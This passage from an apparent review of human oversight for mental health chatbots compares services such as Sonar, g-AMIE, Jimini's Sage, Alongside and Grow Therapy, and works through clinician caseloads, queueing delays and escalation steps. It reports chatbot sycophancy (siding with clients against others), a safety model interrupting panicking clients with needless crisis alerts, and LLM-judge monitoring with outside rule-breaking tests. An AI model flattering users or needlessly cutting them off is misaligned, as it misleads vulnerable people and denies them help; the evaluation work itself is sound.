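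That figure appears in Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an assessment by an American organisation that rates technology for families. By then, Sonar was available to more than 25,000 young people. Staff whom Sonar calls coaches send the messages. They have a degree in psychology, social work or a similar subject and 40 to 60 hours of training, but they are not licensed clinicians. Licensed clinicians watch the conversations in real time, step in when a coach needs more experienced help, and review transcripts afterwards. Sonar is therefore human-in-the-loop in the strict sense because coaches send the messages, but the clinicians' supervision is human-on-the-loop.

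Common Sense Media's researchers tested the service by posing as a student with signs of disordered eating and, separately, of psychosis. Both times, Sonar staff phoned the emergency contact and told the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure, while the supposed student was still talking with the coach. This is better evidence than a company's description of its own procedures, because outsiders saw what happened. But two staged crises can't show how quickly Sonar responds at its busiest. By the company's account, a coach has about 15 active conversations in an average hour and sometimes 30 or more, which would leave two minutes or less for each.

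Common Sense Media worries that coaches may come to approve the suggested replies without really judging them. It recommends training on typical AI errors, incentives for catching them and regular reviews of the logs. Sonar has no peer-reviewed evaluation yet, so there is no independent count of the bad suggestions that its coaches caught or let through. A school could ask how often coaches change a suggestion, but the answer would be hard to interpret, because a coach who accepts 98% of them may be getting good suggestions or may have stopped reading them. Sonar could find out which by deliberately inserting faulty suggestions and checking whether coaches catch them.

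Google has tested a form of approval that doesn't require anyone to monitor the conversation as it happens. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a chatbot built for general medicine rather than therapy. It asks patients about their symptoms and medical history, but it is not allowed to give a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or lifestyle change tailored to the patient. A second program checks each reply and removes any such advice. Once the chatbot has enough information, it ends the conversation and drafts a medical note and a message to the patient.

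A physician then opens a screen that shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. They can edit the note and the message, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or treatment plan until the physician decides. During the conversation, only the second program checks g-AMIE's questions before the patient sees them.

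The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career physicians did the same job, taking a history, withholding all advice and passing the case to an overseeing physician. Independent physicians generally rated g-AMIE's history-taking and proposed plans above those of the human groups, and the final decisions were also better with g-AMIE. Overseeing g-AMIE took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

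These results call for caution, partly because the time comparison is between separate studies. The clinicians were also working under an unfamiliar restriction, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Good final decisions may come from good chatbot drafts or from physicians who repaired bad ones, and a hospital would need to know which before deciding how carefully physicians must check. The researchers reproduce one draft note that failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. An omission like this is hard to catch in review because, unlike a wrong sentence, it isn't on the screen for the physician to notice.

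The design would be hard to use for therapy, because it depends on separating the questions from the advice. A patient with a rash can answer questions now and wait for the diagnosis, but in therapy the conversation is the treatment. Asking someone what they think failing an exam means about them is already a therapeutic technique, so there is no single message for a clinician to hold back. A therapy service could still require approval for decisions made at a definite moment, such as the result of an assessment, a new set of exercises or a move to more intensive care.

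### When the therapist can open every conversation

Jimini Health's chatbot, Sage, talks with patients between their therapy sessions without waiting for approval. *Jimini Gets $17M for Platform That Combines AI Therapy, Human Oversight* (Freedman, 2026) reports that every interaction is visible to the supervising clinician and that Sage follows the clinician's protocol instead of improvising a care plan. A company can truthfully call every interaction visible even if nobody reads the transcripts, so the quality of the supervision depends on how the therapist uses that access.

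One client's story in Choosing Therapy's *Jimini Review* is some evidence that therapists do read the conversations. The client told Sage about some sources of stress. The next day, her therapist messaged her to say they had seen the conversation, and asked whether she remembered thinking as a child that it was her role to manage other people's stress. This shows what a treating clinician can add, since an automatic safety check would have had no reason to flag the conversation, and a reviewing clinician who didn't know the client would probably have passed over it as harmless.

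It is still only one conversation, and the client was writing a review for a site that may earn commissions from the companies it covers. At the time, sessions started at $200 and Jimini itself matched clients with experienced therapists. The company has since moved towards supplying Sage to large clinical organisations, where therapists may have fuller caseloads and no paid time for reading. A clinic that wants to know whether its therapists read the conversations could have the software record what share of them a clinician opened, and how soon after each one ended.

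Other tools show clinicians less. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care With AI-Enhanced Group Cognitive Behavioral*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) gave 19 Romanian university students a chatbot to use between weekly group sessions and counted how many conversations were shared with the therapist. Students may write more freely if nobody reads along by default, but then the therapist learns only what they choose to show. The researchers say that no inappropriate chatbot interactions occurred. They measured this by counting conversations reported as inappropriate, so the finding may depend on students recognising bad replies. They also excluded anyone with a current psychiatric disorder or suicidal thoughts.

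Alongside, a well-being app for American schoolchildren, keeps conversations confidential unless a student expresses a risk of harm. The chatbot then asks the student structured questions, and the school counsellor receives the answers but not the earlier chat. In Common Sense Media's simulated crises, the alerts reached school staff and a person followed up with the guardian. But the software labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor with a long list of alerts could easily have skipped it. Because counsellors can't read the earlier chat, they have to rely more on the software's assessment of it.

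### Grow Therapy: software chooses what people read

Grow Therapy, an American company, connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed mental health clinicians and offers a chatbot called "coach" for use between sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. They argue that having clinicians review every conversation would be impractical and might make the service less safe, because reviewers' attention fades when they check uneventful conversations for a long time. Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow, one advises it, and one is collaborating with it on research, and no outside group has checked the results.

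Grow calls its system a three-layer framework. The first layer is the work done before a client uses the tool. Clinical psychologists wrote instructions that limit the chatbot to reflection and practising skills. It is supposed to send the client back to their therapist, or to other suitable help, instead of giving a diagnosis, recommending medication, changing a treatment plan, guiding work on trauma or handling a crisis. The team tests new versions on many-message simulated conversations. In one, the simulated client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking higher doses of a drug than their doctor prescribed. A chatbot that judges each message separately could easily miss this.

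An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's conversations against a written rubric, marks these tests. In one sample conversation, a simulated client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the chatbot agrees that the friendship is draining and suggests distance without asking about the friend's side. The judge rated this unacceptable for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Clinicians compare a sample of the judge's scores with their own, but Scult and colleagues don't report how often the two sets agree. An outside security company also tries to make the chatbot break its rules. Versions that pass the tests then run alongside the current version with real clients so the team can compare them.

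The second layer works during the conversation. While the coaching model writes a reply, a separate language model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence at home or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the chatbot asks a follow-up question, such as whether the client feels safe at home, and suggests sources of support. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist through the company's online portal. The therapist then decides whether to restore access.

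Therapists can also read their clients' coaching conversations and switch the tool off for one client or for all of them. Grow gives the treating clinician much the same visibility as Jimini does, but Scult and colleagues don't report how many therapists use it or how soon therapists see a safety notice. A therapist who is asleep won't see a message in a portal, so a client who writes about suicide at night may have only a paused chat and a phone number until morning. Sonar's staff, by contrast, phoned the family during the conversation.

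In the third layer, the LLM judge scores every conversation after it ends, and psychologists and clinical social workers review some of them. They give priority to conversations in which the safety model stepped in, look more often at those with low scores or unusual length, and add a random sample of unflagged ones for comparison. *Responsible AI in mental health*, a white paper from the company (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026), says that staff review "a portion of all interactions". Neither document gives the size of that portion.

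#### Two faults that reviewers found

Reviewers noticed that the safety model was treating symptoms of panic as a crisis, so clients who described them were interrupted and given crisis resources they didn't need. The team adjusted the model's thresholds, and Scult and colleagues say that false alarms then fell and the model got no worse at detecting real danger. They give no figures for either claim. The second needs especially good evidence, because the team would have to know which dangerous conversations the model missed before and after the change.

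How much a false alarm matters depends on what the alarm does. The developers of the chatbot Clare R deliberately set its filter to flag too much and had people check what it flagged, an approach Olisaeloka and colleagues count among the more careful designs in their review. If a flag only adds a conversation to a reviewer's queue, a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time. At Grow, a serious flag also stops the conversation, so a false alarm can cut off a client in the middle of a panic attack.

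Grow's order of priority also makes the safety model's false alarms easier to find than the dangerous conversations it fails to detect. Reviewers look first at conversations that the model interrupted, which include its false alarms. They will see a dangerous conversation that it failed to detect only if the conversation scored badly for some other reason, ran unusually long or turned up in the random sample.

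The other fault was sycophancy. When clients described conflicts with other people, the chatbot tended to accept and reinforce their view of the other person instead of helping them consider their own part. The reviewers traced some of this to the chatbot's memory, because it increasingly adopted the client's point of view as it took in more of their account over many messages. The team reduced how much earlier conversation the model could use, and the LLM judge's sycophancy scores improved, though the paper doesn't report by how much.

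This fix may have a drawback, because a shorter memory makes it harder for a chatbot to carry disclosures such as suicidal thoughts over into later sessions. Common Sense Media wants Alongside to do this, and it criticises several mental health apps for forgetting serious things that users told them earlier. Grow's separate safety model may still receive the earlier context, which would limit the damage, but Scult and colleagues don't report whether the team checked for this problem.

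Still, the two examples are the best part of the paper because they show that clinicians' reading of conversations led to changes in the software. Neither fault would have looked disastrous in a single conversation, so reviewers had to see enough similar cases to recognise a pattern.

#### What "four times" means

The paper's main result is that human reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations the LLM judge had flagged as in those it had not. If true, this is a good reason to let the judge choose what clinicians read, since they will find more problems per hour in flagged conversations than in random ones. But we can't tell from this ratio how many conversations were poor or how many of those the judge missed.

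Suppose that the judge flagged 10% of Grow's conversations, an invented figure. All three situations below are consistent with "four times".

| Poor quality among unflagged | Poor quality among flagged | Poor conversations flagged | Poor conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 20% | 7,100 | 15,900 |
| 20% | 80% | 28,200 | 63,500 |

The first row describes a good chatbot, and the last describes one that needs urgent repair. In all three rows, the judge flags only about 31% of the poor conversations, because the unflagged group is nine times as large. To flag half of the poor ones at the same ratio, it would have to flag a fifth of all conversations, or about 70,000. Scult and colleagues write that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". Readers can't check this, because the paper reports neither the share of conversations flagged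 nor the rate of poor quality in either group.

The paper also doesn't report how many conversations the clinicians reviewed, how many hours they spent or how many dangerous conversations the safety model missed. Nor does it say whether reviewers could see the judge's score before giving their own opinion. If they could, some of the agreement may come from reviewers following the score. A judge that is good at spotting dull or one-sided coaching also may not help find a client who hints at suicide.

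Scult and colleagues also found that clinicians were less likely to see a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety model had stepped in. They think the safety model had often already moved the conversation in a better direction. The judge may also give low scores to conversations simply because a safety pause cut them short. In that case, Grow's reviewers would be spending their time correcting the judge's mistakes about conversations that had gone as they should.

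Scult and colleagues also report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations, according to automatic scoring. Ramotar and colleagues call similar results "early signals, not clinical proof". The caution is justified because a chatbot could produce the same change by flattering people.

### The services compared

The table shows what each service lets clinicians or other staff see and do, and the main evidence that the arrangement works.

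| Service | Who sees what | When | What they can do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot trial | Trained staff read every reply | After the participant receives it | Contact the participant about a risk or a wrong reply | 28 interventions among 106 people |
| Sonar | A coach handles every message, and clinicians watch live | Before the student receives it | Edit or replace the reply; phone the family and school | Calls within 15 minutes in outsiders' simulated crises |
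| g-AMIE (general medicine) | A physician sees the transcript, note and draft advice | After the conversation, before any advice | Edit and send the advice, or ask for a consultation | Good results in 60 scenarios with actors |
| Jimini's Sage | The treating clinician can open every conversation | After the patient receives the replies | Message the patient or raise it in the next session | One client's account of a therapist who read a conversation |
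| Alongside | School staff see alerts and answers to set questions | After the software detects a risk | Contact the student and guardian | Staff followed up simulated crises, but the software labelled one suicidal disclosure as no risk |
| Grow Therapy: therapist | Can open clients' conversations and receives safety notices | During or after the conversation | Restore access or switch the tool off | No figures on how often therapists read or respond |
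| Grow Therapy: reviewing clinicians | Read a selection, mostly chosen by software | After the conversation | Have the company change the instructions, thresholds or memory | Two faults corrected; "four times" without a base rate |

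## How many conversations one clinician can oversee

No published study seems to have measured how many therapy chatbot conversations one clinician can safely oversee. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes Sona, a chatbot whose clinicians contact users after a suicide alert. Glasner and colleagues call the clinical capacity that such services need "poorly understood". *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which a clinician reviewed every alert, but the participants were at fairly low risk, and the workload with higher-risk users has yet to be tested.

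Researchers could find a safe limit by giving reviewers different workloads, including some conversations that experts have judged dangerous, and counting how many of those the reviewers miss at each workload. Until someone does this, the best guide is how long clinicians spend on similar work. That gives only an upper limit, because a clinician with time to open 100 transcripts may lose focus and read the last 50 badly.

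### How much time guided digital therapy takes

The best time records come from guided digital therapy. *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions* (Brunner, Støme and Kenter, 2026) collected 54 studies published since 2005. Clinicians spent a mean of 214.57 minutes, or about three and a half hours, on each patient over a course averaging 10.6 weeks. The figures ranged from 46 to 1,198 minutes, and a few very time-consuming treatments raised the mean above the median of about 147 minutes.

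Longer courses took more time, and course length explained about 41% of the variation between studies. The mean gives every study equal weight, so a trial with 17 patients counts as much as an Australian online clinic with 10,393, where clinicians spent 172 minutes per patient.

A bigger problem is that 48 of the 54 studies counted only direct work with patients, such as messages, calls and checking progress on the platform. Few quantified record-keeping, referrals, supervision or training.

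*Internet-versus group-administered cognitive behaviour therapy for panic disorder in a psychiatric setting* (Bergström, Andersson and colleagues, 2010) reports 35.4 minutes of therapist time per patient over ten weeks, but this covers only answering emails, about eleven per patient at three minutes each. A psychiatrist also interviewed the patients in person before and after treatment, which cost €65 per patient, three times as much as the therapist's emails. Similarly, most of ieso's 1.6 hours of clinician time per participant went on the initial assessment.

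*Cost-effectiveness of internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy and physical exercise for depression* (Kraepelien, Mattsson and colleagues, 2018) reports a more typical 194 minutes over twelve weeks, or about 16 minutes a week. In *Feasibility, acceptability and potential effects of internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy* (Berglund, Eklund and colleagues, 2026), a small Swedish study of treatment for prolonged grief, therapists were instructed to spend about 30 minutes a week on written feedback. They also phoned participants who got worse or reported suicidal thoughts, but nobody recorded how many of these calls they made, even though the calls are the part of the workload that matters most for planning a safety service.

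### The Bergen case study

Brunner and colleagues also asked nine therapists at an online clinic in Bergen, Norway, to record all the time they spent on individual patients during a typical week. The clinic treats depression, anxiety, insomnia, adult ADHD and several other conditions. Its therapists write to each patient at least once a week and read the patient's assignments.

Across 95 patients, the therapists spent an average of 54.95 minutes per patient per week, only 14.56 of them on the treatment platform. They spent the other 40 or so on work such as interviews, phone calls, medical records and referrals. Six of the therapists then recorded this off-platform work in more detail for three hours. Diagnostic interviews and record-keeping each took about 30% of it, while meetings and communication with colleagues each took about 20%.

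Over a course of 10.6 weeks, 14.56 minutes a week would come to 154 minutes, very close to the median in the published studies. The typical published figure may therefore cover only a fraction of the real work. However, the Bergen data cover only one week at one clinic. Nearly a third of the patients were in the ADHD programme, and Brunner and colleagues warn that the split may not be representative. They still expect guided digital therapy to take less time than face-to-face therapy, where therapists also have to write records.

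Poor software adds to this work. If the platform does not connect to the clinic's medical records, therapists have to copy information from one system to the other. A chatbot company could reduce reading time with good summaries and still leave its clinicians with most of their workload.

Digital work can even increase the total time therapists spend on each patient. Kooistra and colleagues studied a blended treatment for depression in which therapists spent 840 minutes per patient, roughly the same as in standard face-to-face treatment. Kenter and colleagues recorded 1,198 minutes in a Dutch service, more than face-to-face treatment took there. Patients in the blended treatment averaged 24.5 face-to-face sessions as well as four or five online modules. Kenter's team attributed the extra time to a lack of clear guidance, which led therapists to add the modules to their usual treatment instead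 of replacing sessions with them. The same could easily happen with a chatbot if therapists have to read transcripts on top of a full schedule of appointments.

### From minutes to caseloads

A clinician's capacity is the time available divided by the time each patient needs:

patients per clinician = available minutes per week ÷ minutes per patient per week

Suppose a full-time clinician has 1,800 minutes (30 hours) a week for work on individual patients, and the rest goes on training, general meetings and breaks. The table applies the formula to the figures above.

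| What the figure counts | Minutes per patient per week | Patients per clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Answering emails (Bergström and colleagues) | 3.5 | 508 |
| Work on the platform in Bergen | 14.56 | 124 |
| Online treatment of depression (Kraepelien and colleagues) | 16.2 | 111 |
| The review's mean, spread over 10.6 weeks | 20.2 | 89 |
| Recommended feedback time (Berglund and colleagues) | 30 | 60 |
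| All patient-related work in Bergen | 54.95 | 33 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 15, mostly because they count different things. A service that hires one clinician per 124 patients, then expects those clinicians to also do the interviews and keep the records, will need nearly four times as many clinicians as it hired.

The last row is the safest starting point for a service whose clinicians do all this work themselves. If other staff did the diagnostic interviews, each therapist might manage about 42 patients, but the service would have to pay them for that work. Even 33 patients per therapist is untested, because the Bergen therapists recorded time for only about 11 each, or roughly ten hours a week. Nobody knows whether their feedback would have stayed as good with three times as many patients.

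### Three ways to staff a chatbot

Patients in guided programmes usually complete about one module a week, which limits how much the clinician has to read. Chatbot users can write at any hour and at any length, so it makes more sense to measure a clinician's chatbot workload in conversations or alerts than in patients.

#### Reading every conversation

Grow Therapy's chatbot averaged about 1,160 conversations a day. If a clinician needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all takes about 97 hours a day. Over a seven-day week, that would occupy 23 full-time clinicians reading for 30 hours each. The five minutes is an assumption. Two minutes per conversation would require nine clinicians, and ten minutes would require 45.

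Scult and colleagues argue that full review would be impractical, and it would be if a clinician had to approve each reply before the client saw it. Their argument is weaker if clinicians read the conversations afterwards, because Grow could divide the reading among the clients' own therapists. More than half of the 25,000 clinicians in its network have at least one client who uses the chatbot. Divided among 12,500 therapists, the reading would take each an average of about three minutes a week.

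Therapists with several talkative clients would have more to review than the average, and someone would have to pay for the time. But three minutes from a therapist who knows the client may be more useful than the same time from a stranger. At Grow's current volume, cost alone is a weak argument against this kind of review.

#### Answering alerts

In the second phase of the Sona study, 650 users triggered 284 alerts in 30 days. At that rate, 10,000 users would trigger about 4,370 alerts a month. If each alert takes 30 minutes to read, follow up and document, they would require about 2,185 hours a month, or about 18 full-time clinicians at 120 hours each.

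Glasner and colleagues do not report the time per alert or the size of their team, so the 30 minutes is also an assumption. An unanswered phone call takes much less time, but staff may have to try again over several days. A user with an immediate plan for suicide can occupy two people for much longer.

The definition of an alert matters at least as much. Of the 284 alerts, 234 came from item 9 of the PHQ-9, because any answer above "not at all" triggered one. The other 50 came from what users told the chatbot. Responding only to those 50 would take about three clinicians per 10,000 users instead of 18, but the service would ignore people who report suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire and never mention them in conversation.

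The rate would probably be lower in an ordinary service. The researchers recruited people with at least mild symptoms, and 133 of them gave a worrying answer to item 9 when they signed up, so established users might trigger fewer alerts each month. In the pilot mentioned earlier, 8% of participants triggered an alert, and none needed a phone call. Among 10,000 such users, 800 alerts at five minutes each would take 67 hours, or about half of one clinician's month. A company could accurately report this workload from a trial of low-risk volunteers and still have too few clinicians once it admitted everyone.

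#### Reading a fixed sample

A service could also read a fixed number of conversations each week, however many take place. Reading 200 conversations at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, a little over half of a full-time post. At Grow's volume, this would cover 2.5% of conversations. If use grew tenfold, the reading time would stay the same and the share read would fall to 0.25%.

The smaller share matters less than it seems for measuring how often a common fault occurs, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, but it matters a great deal for finding a particular person in danger. If ten conversations a week were dangerous, the sample would include about one of them every four weeks and miss the other 39. If use and the number of dangerous conversations both grew tenfold, the sample would still include about one every four weeks but miss 399.

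### Why averages mislead

The estimate of 18 clinicians assumes that alerts arrive at a steady pace and that every clinician is always busy, but alerts come in clusters. In the Sona study, 172 people triggered all 284 alerts, so some triggered more than one. A service that enrols a whole university in one week will get a burst of alerts from the first questionnaire.

When alerts arrive at random, waiting times rise slowly at first and then very steeply as clinicians approach full use. Queueing theory has a simple formula for one clinician who deals with alerts in order, if both the gaps between alerts and the handling times vary randomly (technically, if both follow an exponential distribution):

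average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of the clinician's time spent on alerts. If each alert took 30 minutes on average, the clinician could handle at most 20 in ten hours.

| Alerts per ten hours | Share of time busy | Average wait before a clinician starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 2 hours |
| 18 | 90% | 4.5 hours |
| 19 | 95% | 9.5 hours |

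Going from 16 alerts to 19 makes the average wait almost five times as long, because a clinician can't save up quiet time. If no alerts arrive for an hour and then three arrive together, two people have to wait even though the clinician was free for the hour before. The waits in the table are long-run averages, so the wait would not reach 9.5 hours in the first shift. If every alert took exactly 30 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

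The Sona team began contacting users an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert. To match that average in this example, a single clinician would have to be free more than 70% of the time. This idle time makes a fast response possible, though it looks like waste to a finance department.

Larger teams can work closer to full capacity. If ten clinicians shared one queue and were each busy 90% of the time, the average wait would be about 20 minutes instead of 4.5 hours, because all ten are unlikely to stay busy for long. Putting urgent cases first also helps, if the software can identify them. Even so, a service with 10,000 users and exactly 18 clinicians would have no spare capacity, and its queue would tend to keep growing. It would need about 23 clinicians to keep them busy 80% of the time.

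A strict deadline requires even more spare capacity. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) mentions Mo, a medical chatbot from the company Alan, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Alan therefore needs enough physicians for its busiest 15 minutes, not just for its average day. Vedadi and colleagues write that reviewing later "removes this bottleneck" of clinician availability. Reviewing later does remove the need to staff for sudden peaks, because the work can wait until a quieter hour, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of work. If the average workload exceeds clinicians' hours, the backlog grows whether they review live or later.

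#### Nights and weekends

If each clinician works 30 hours a week on patients, a service needs nearly six of them to keep one on duty for all 168 hours of the week. This minimum is especially hard on small services. At Sona's alert rate, 500 users would generate about 109 hours of work a month, which is less than one clinician can do, but the service would still need nearly six clinicians to cover every hour.

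Sona had staff on duty 24 hours a day, but only five days a week. The app gave people the questionnaire only during staffed hours, and just 3 of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend. But people could tell the chatbot at any time that they wanted to die, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations (16%) came at a weekend.

Many services deal with this by showing the number of a crisis line, which passes the work to somebody else's staff. In the United States, that is usually 988, a national line that routes calls to more than 200 local centres. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) cites a survey in which 71% of the centres' leaders called their centre understaffed, and almost 90% had difficulty getting the resources to hire. A chatbot company that relies on 988 at night should account for these shortages in its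 safety plan, because its own response times don't include how long users then wait for a person.

### Ratios from other kinds of work

Text-based crisis lines are the closest comparison, because one person often handles several conversations at once. The Veterans Crisis Line in the United States allows each responder up to two chats or text conversations at a time. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), an audit for the US Senate, found more than 2,000 cases between 2021 and 2024 in which a responder had more than two. Managers told the auditors that this put the people contacting the line at risk and should not happen. The chat software now enforces the limit, but the text-messaging software can't.

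Even handling two conversations at once was associated with worse service. Responders took about a minute on average to send their first reply to a text when they were already in another conversation, and less than half a minute when they weren't. People gave up before anyone answered in 5% of chats where the responder was already in another conversation, compared with 2% of other chats. This doesn't prove that the second conversation caused the problem, because responders take two at once mainly when the line is busy, and people wait longer at busy times.

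About half of the responders answered a survey. Of those who handle chats, 43% said their workload can make it hard to be fully attuned to customers and ensure their safety, compared with 31% of those on the main phone line. Phone responders get time to write their notes after a call, while chat responders must write them during the conversation.

The crisis line employs more than 1,000 responders, yet it does not know how many it needs for chat. Its records show which responders are assigned to chats, but not how long they spend on the conversations or the notes. It therefore relies on past staffing targets, such as 30 responders for a day shift. Chatbot companies could avoid this problem cheaply by having their software log when a clinician opens a conversation and when they finish with it.

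The most direct attempt to find a limit is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Concurrent Sessions and Counselors' Attention Allocation* (2023), which analysed 54,716 sessions at Open Up, a free, text-based counselling service. The researchers calculated an attention score for each session, where 1.0 meant the counsellor attended only to that client. They put the acceptable minimum at about 0.4, which corresponds to two or three sessions at once.

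Sessions that overlapped with others lasted longer, ended early more often and left clients less satisfied on average. The researchers still conclude that counsellors can run several sessions at once without compromising quality, by which they mean that quality stayed above a threshold they had set. With a stricter threshold, the limit on simultaneous sessions would be lower. Clients' satisfaction also can't show whether a distracted counsellor missed a hint about suicide.

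A limit of two or three conversations at once seems reasonable for clinicians who exchange messages with people in crisis after an alert. Sonar's coaches, who have about 15 active conversations in an average hour, may be well above that limit, although software drafts their replies and not all of those conversations need attention at the same time. The limit applies less well to clinicians who only watch a chatbot. Watching takes less effort than writing, so one person might follow more conversations, but the chatbot keeps replying while the clinician is looking elsewhere, whereas a crisis line conversation pauses when the responder turns to someone else.

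Anaesthesia research has compared patient outcomes at different supervision ratios. In many American hospitals, one anaesthetist supervises several operations at once while a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager and colleagues, 2022) compared nearly 580,000 patients at 23 hospitals. After adjustment for other risks, 5.06% of patients died or had a serious complication when the anaesthetist covered one to two operations on average, compared with 5.25% for two to three and 5.75% for three to four. The study was observational, so the busier anaesthetists may have differed in other ways.

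The numbers themselves don't apply to chatbots. Every operating room has a trained person who can see trouble and call the anaesthetist, whereas a chatbot conversation has only the software and the patient. If anything, this is a reason to expect chatbot supervision to worsen sooner as the workload grows.

The method Burns and colleagues used transfers better. They did not need an experiment because hospitals already varied in how many operations each anaesthetist covered. Workloads at a chatbot company also vary, from quiet mornings to busy Sunday nights. The company could compare how often its clinicians missed a dangerous conversation, or reached a user too late, with one other case open and with five. To count the misses, it would need a second reviewer to check a sample of the same conversations without knowing the first reviewer's decisions.

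## What gets escalated, and what happens next

Clinicians who answer alerts can help only the patients whose cases are escalated to them, which can happen in four ways: the patient gives a worrying answer on a questionnaire, a detector flags the conversation, the patient asks for a person, or a clinician already in contact with the patient becomes worried. Most services then respond in steps, starting with an on-screen message and, very rarely, ending with a police visit to the patient's home.

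### What sets off an escalation

The simplest trigger is a questionnaire, as with Sona's alerts from item 9 of the PHQ-9. *Procedures for risk management and a review of crisis referrals* (Nielssen, Dear and colleagues, 2015) describes the rules used at MindSpot, a government-funded Australian online clinic where human therapists treat anxiety and depression. At assessment, MindSpot asks people whether they think life is not worth living and whether they plan or intend to end theirs. During treatment, patients complete the PHQ-9 every week. The therapist and senior staff get an alert if a patient reports a new suicidal plan, or if the patient's PHQ-9 total rises by more than five points or passes 20. The rule about rising scores can identify people who are getting much worse but haven't mentioned suicide.

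Questionnaires contain the same question for everyone, so they don't depend on the patient raising the subject. But they record only what is true on the day, and only for people who fill them in.

Detectors differ mainly in how much text they analyze. Grow Therapy's message checker runs while the chatbot is composing its reply, so it can interrupt. Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, also monitors messages as they arrive, in two stages. A fast first model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the false alarms (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Simulations*). If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human support.

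Sona's detector evaluates the whole transcript after the conversation ends, so it has the context to distinguish whether "I can't do this any more" is about quitting a job or ending a life. But if a person mentions suicide at the start of a long conversation, the detector sends no alert until the end. Until then, the chatbot has to respond to the risk itself. It is instructed to ask a direct safety question when several warning signs occur together, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions.

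Some services let patients ask for a clinician themselves, as ieso did. Every service should offer this, but it can't be the main safeguard, because someone who feels like a burden or doesn't want anyone to stop them is unlikely to use it.

Clinicians can also escalate cases that the other triggers miss. MindSpot's therapists can refer a patient urgently if they have reason to believe the danger is imminent. One patient they referred seemed to have an untreated psychotic illness, which questions about suicide would not reveal. According to *Characteristics and Treatment Outcomes for Patients of a Digital Psychology Service*, MindSpot encourages everyone who completes an assessment to discuss the results with a therapist by phone. If a chatbot service's clinicians speak only to people who have triggered an alert, they have far fewer chances to notice problems the software doesn't check for.

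### The escalation ladder

Sona and MindSpot follow much the same steps after a worrying answer:

1. The software immediately shows the contact details of crisis services.
2. A clinician tries to phone the person. At Sona, the clinician also tries text messages and email.
3. The clinician asks a fixed set of questions about suicidal thoughts and past attempts. MindSpot's therapists also ask about access to lethal means and how soon the person might act.
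4. If the danger is not immediate, the clinician and the patient write a safety plan. MindSpot's names at least three people or services that the patient agrees to contact if things get worse.
5. If the patient needs urgent care, the clinician arranges it with a local crisis team or an emergency department.
6. If the clinician can't confirm that the patient is safe, emergency services may make a welfare check, which is a visit to see whether someone is all right.

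The upper steps often need more than one member of staff. At Sona, one clinician tries to keep the person on the phone while a colleague calls their emergency contact. At MindSpot, a shift supervisor supports the therapist during the risk assessment and checks the report afterwards. Shout, a British text line where humans handle every conversation, is organised similarly. According to Mental Health Innovations (2025), the charity that runs it, an algorithm moves urgent texts to the front of the queue, volunteers answer them, and clinical supervisors help to notify other services when someone is at imminent risk.

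Many chatbots have only the first step. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that some of the chatbots in their review offered only fixed text pointing to outside help. They also found that several studies described no way of identifying a crisis, and that no agreed standard exists. When a chatbot displays a crisis number, the case passes to a person only if the user makes the call, though a company may describe the display itself as "escalation".

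Each urgent referral at MindSpot took about three hours of therapist time. MindSpot's staff found the responsible local service, confirmed that it had received the written referral and, in most cases, confirmed that it had contacted the patient. Staff who send a referral and close the case save most of that time, but they won't learn whether anyone has acted on it.

### The Sona study

Glasner and colleagues published the most detailed account so far of what happens after a chatbot raises an alert. They tested Sona's procedure on two groups of American adults from online research panels. In April 2026, 624 people completed the questionnaire and 81 triggered an alert. Clinicians phoned all 81 and reached 25. In the second phase, in July, the researchers added the conversation detector and let clinicians text as well as phone.

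Strictly speaking, the procedure was human-on-the-loop, although Glasner and colleagues call it human-in-the-loop. The second group triggered 284 alerts, 50 of them from conversations. The number of people fell at each later step.

| Second phase | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the first questionnaire | 650 |
| Triggered at least one alert | 172 |
| Reached by a clinician | 73 |
| Completed a suicide risk assessment | 53 |
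| Completed a safety plan | 15 |
| Referred to a crisis service for a welfare check | 1 |

The clinicians quickly tried to contact someone after an alert. Half of the recorded waits before the first attempt were seven minutes or less, and the average was 11.5 minutes, but the researchers could calculate the wait for only 91 of the 284 alerts. They measured it from when the software detected the risk, which for conversations was after the user had finished talking.

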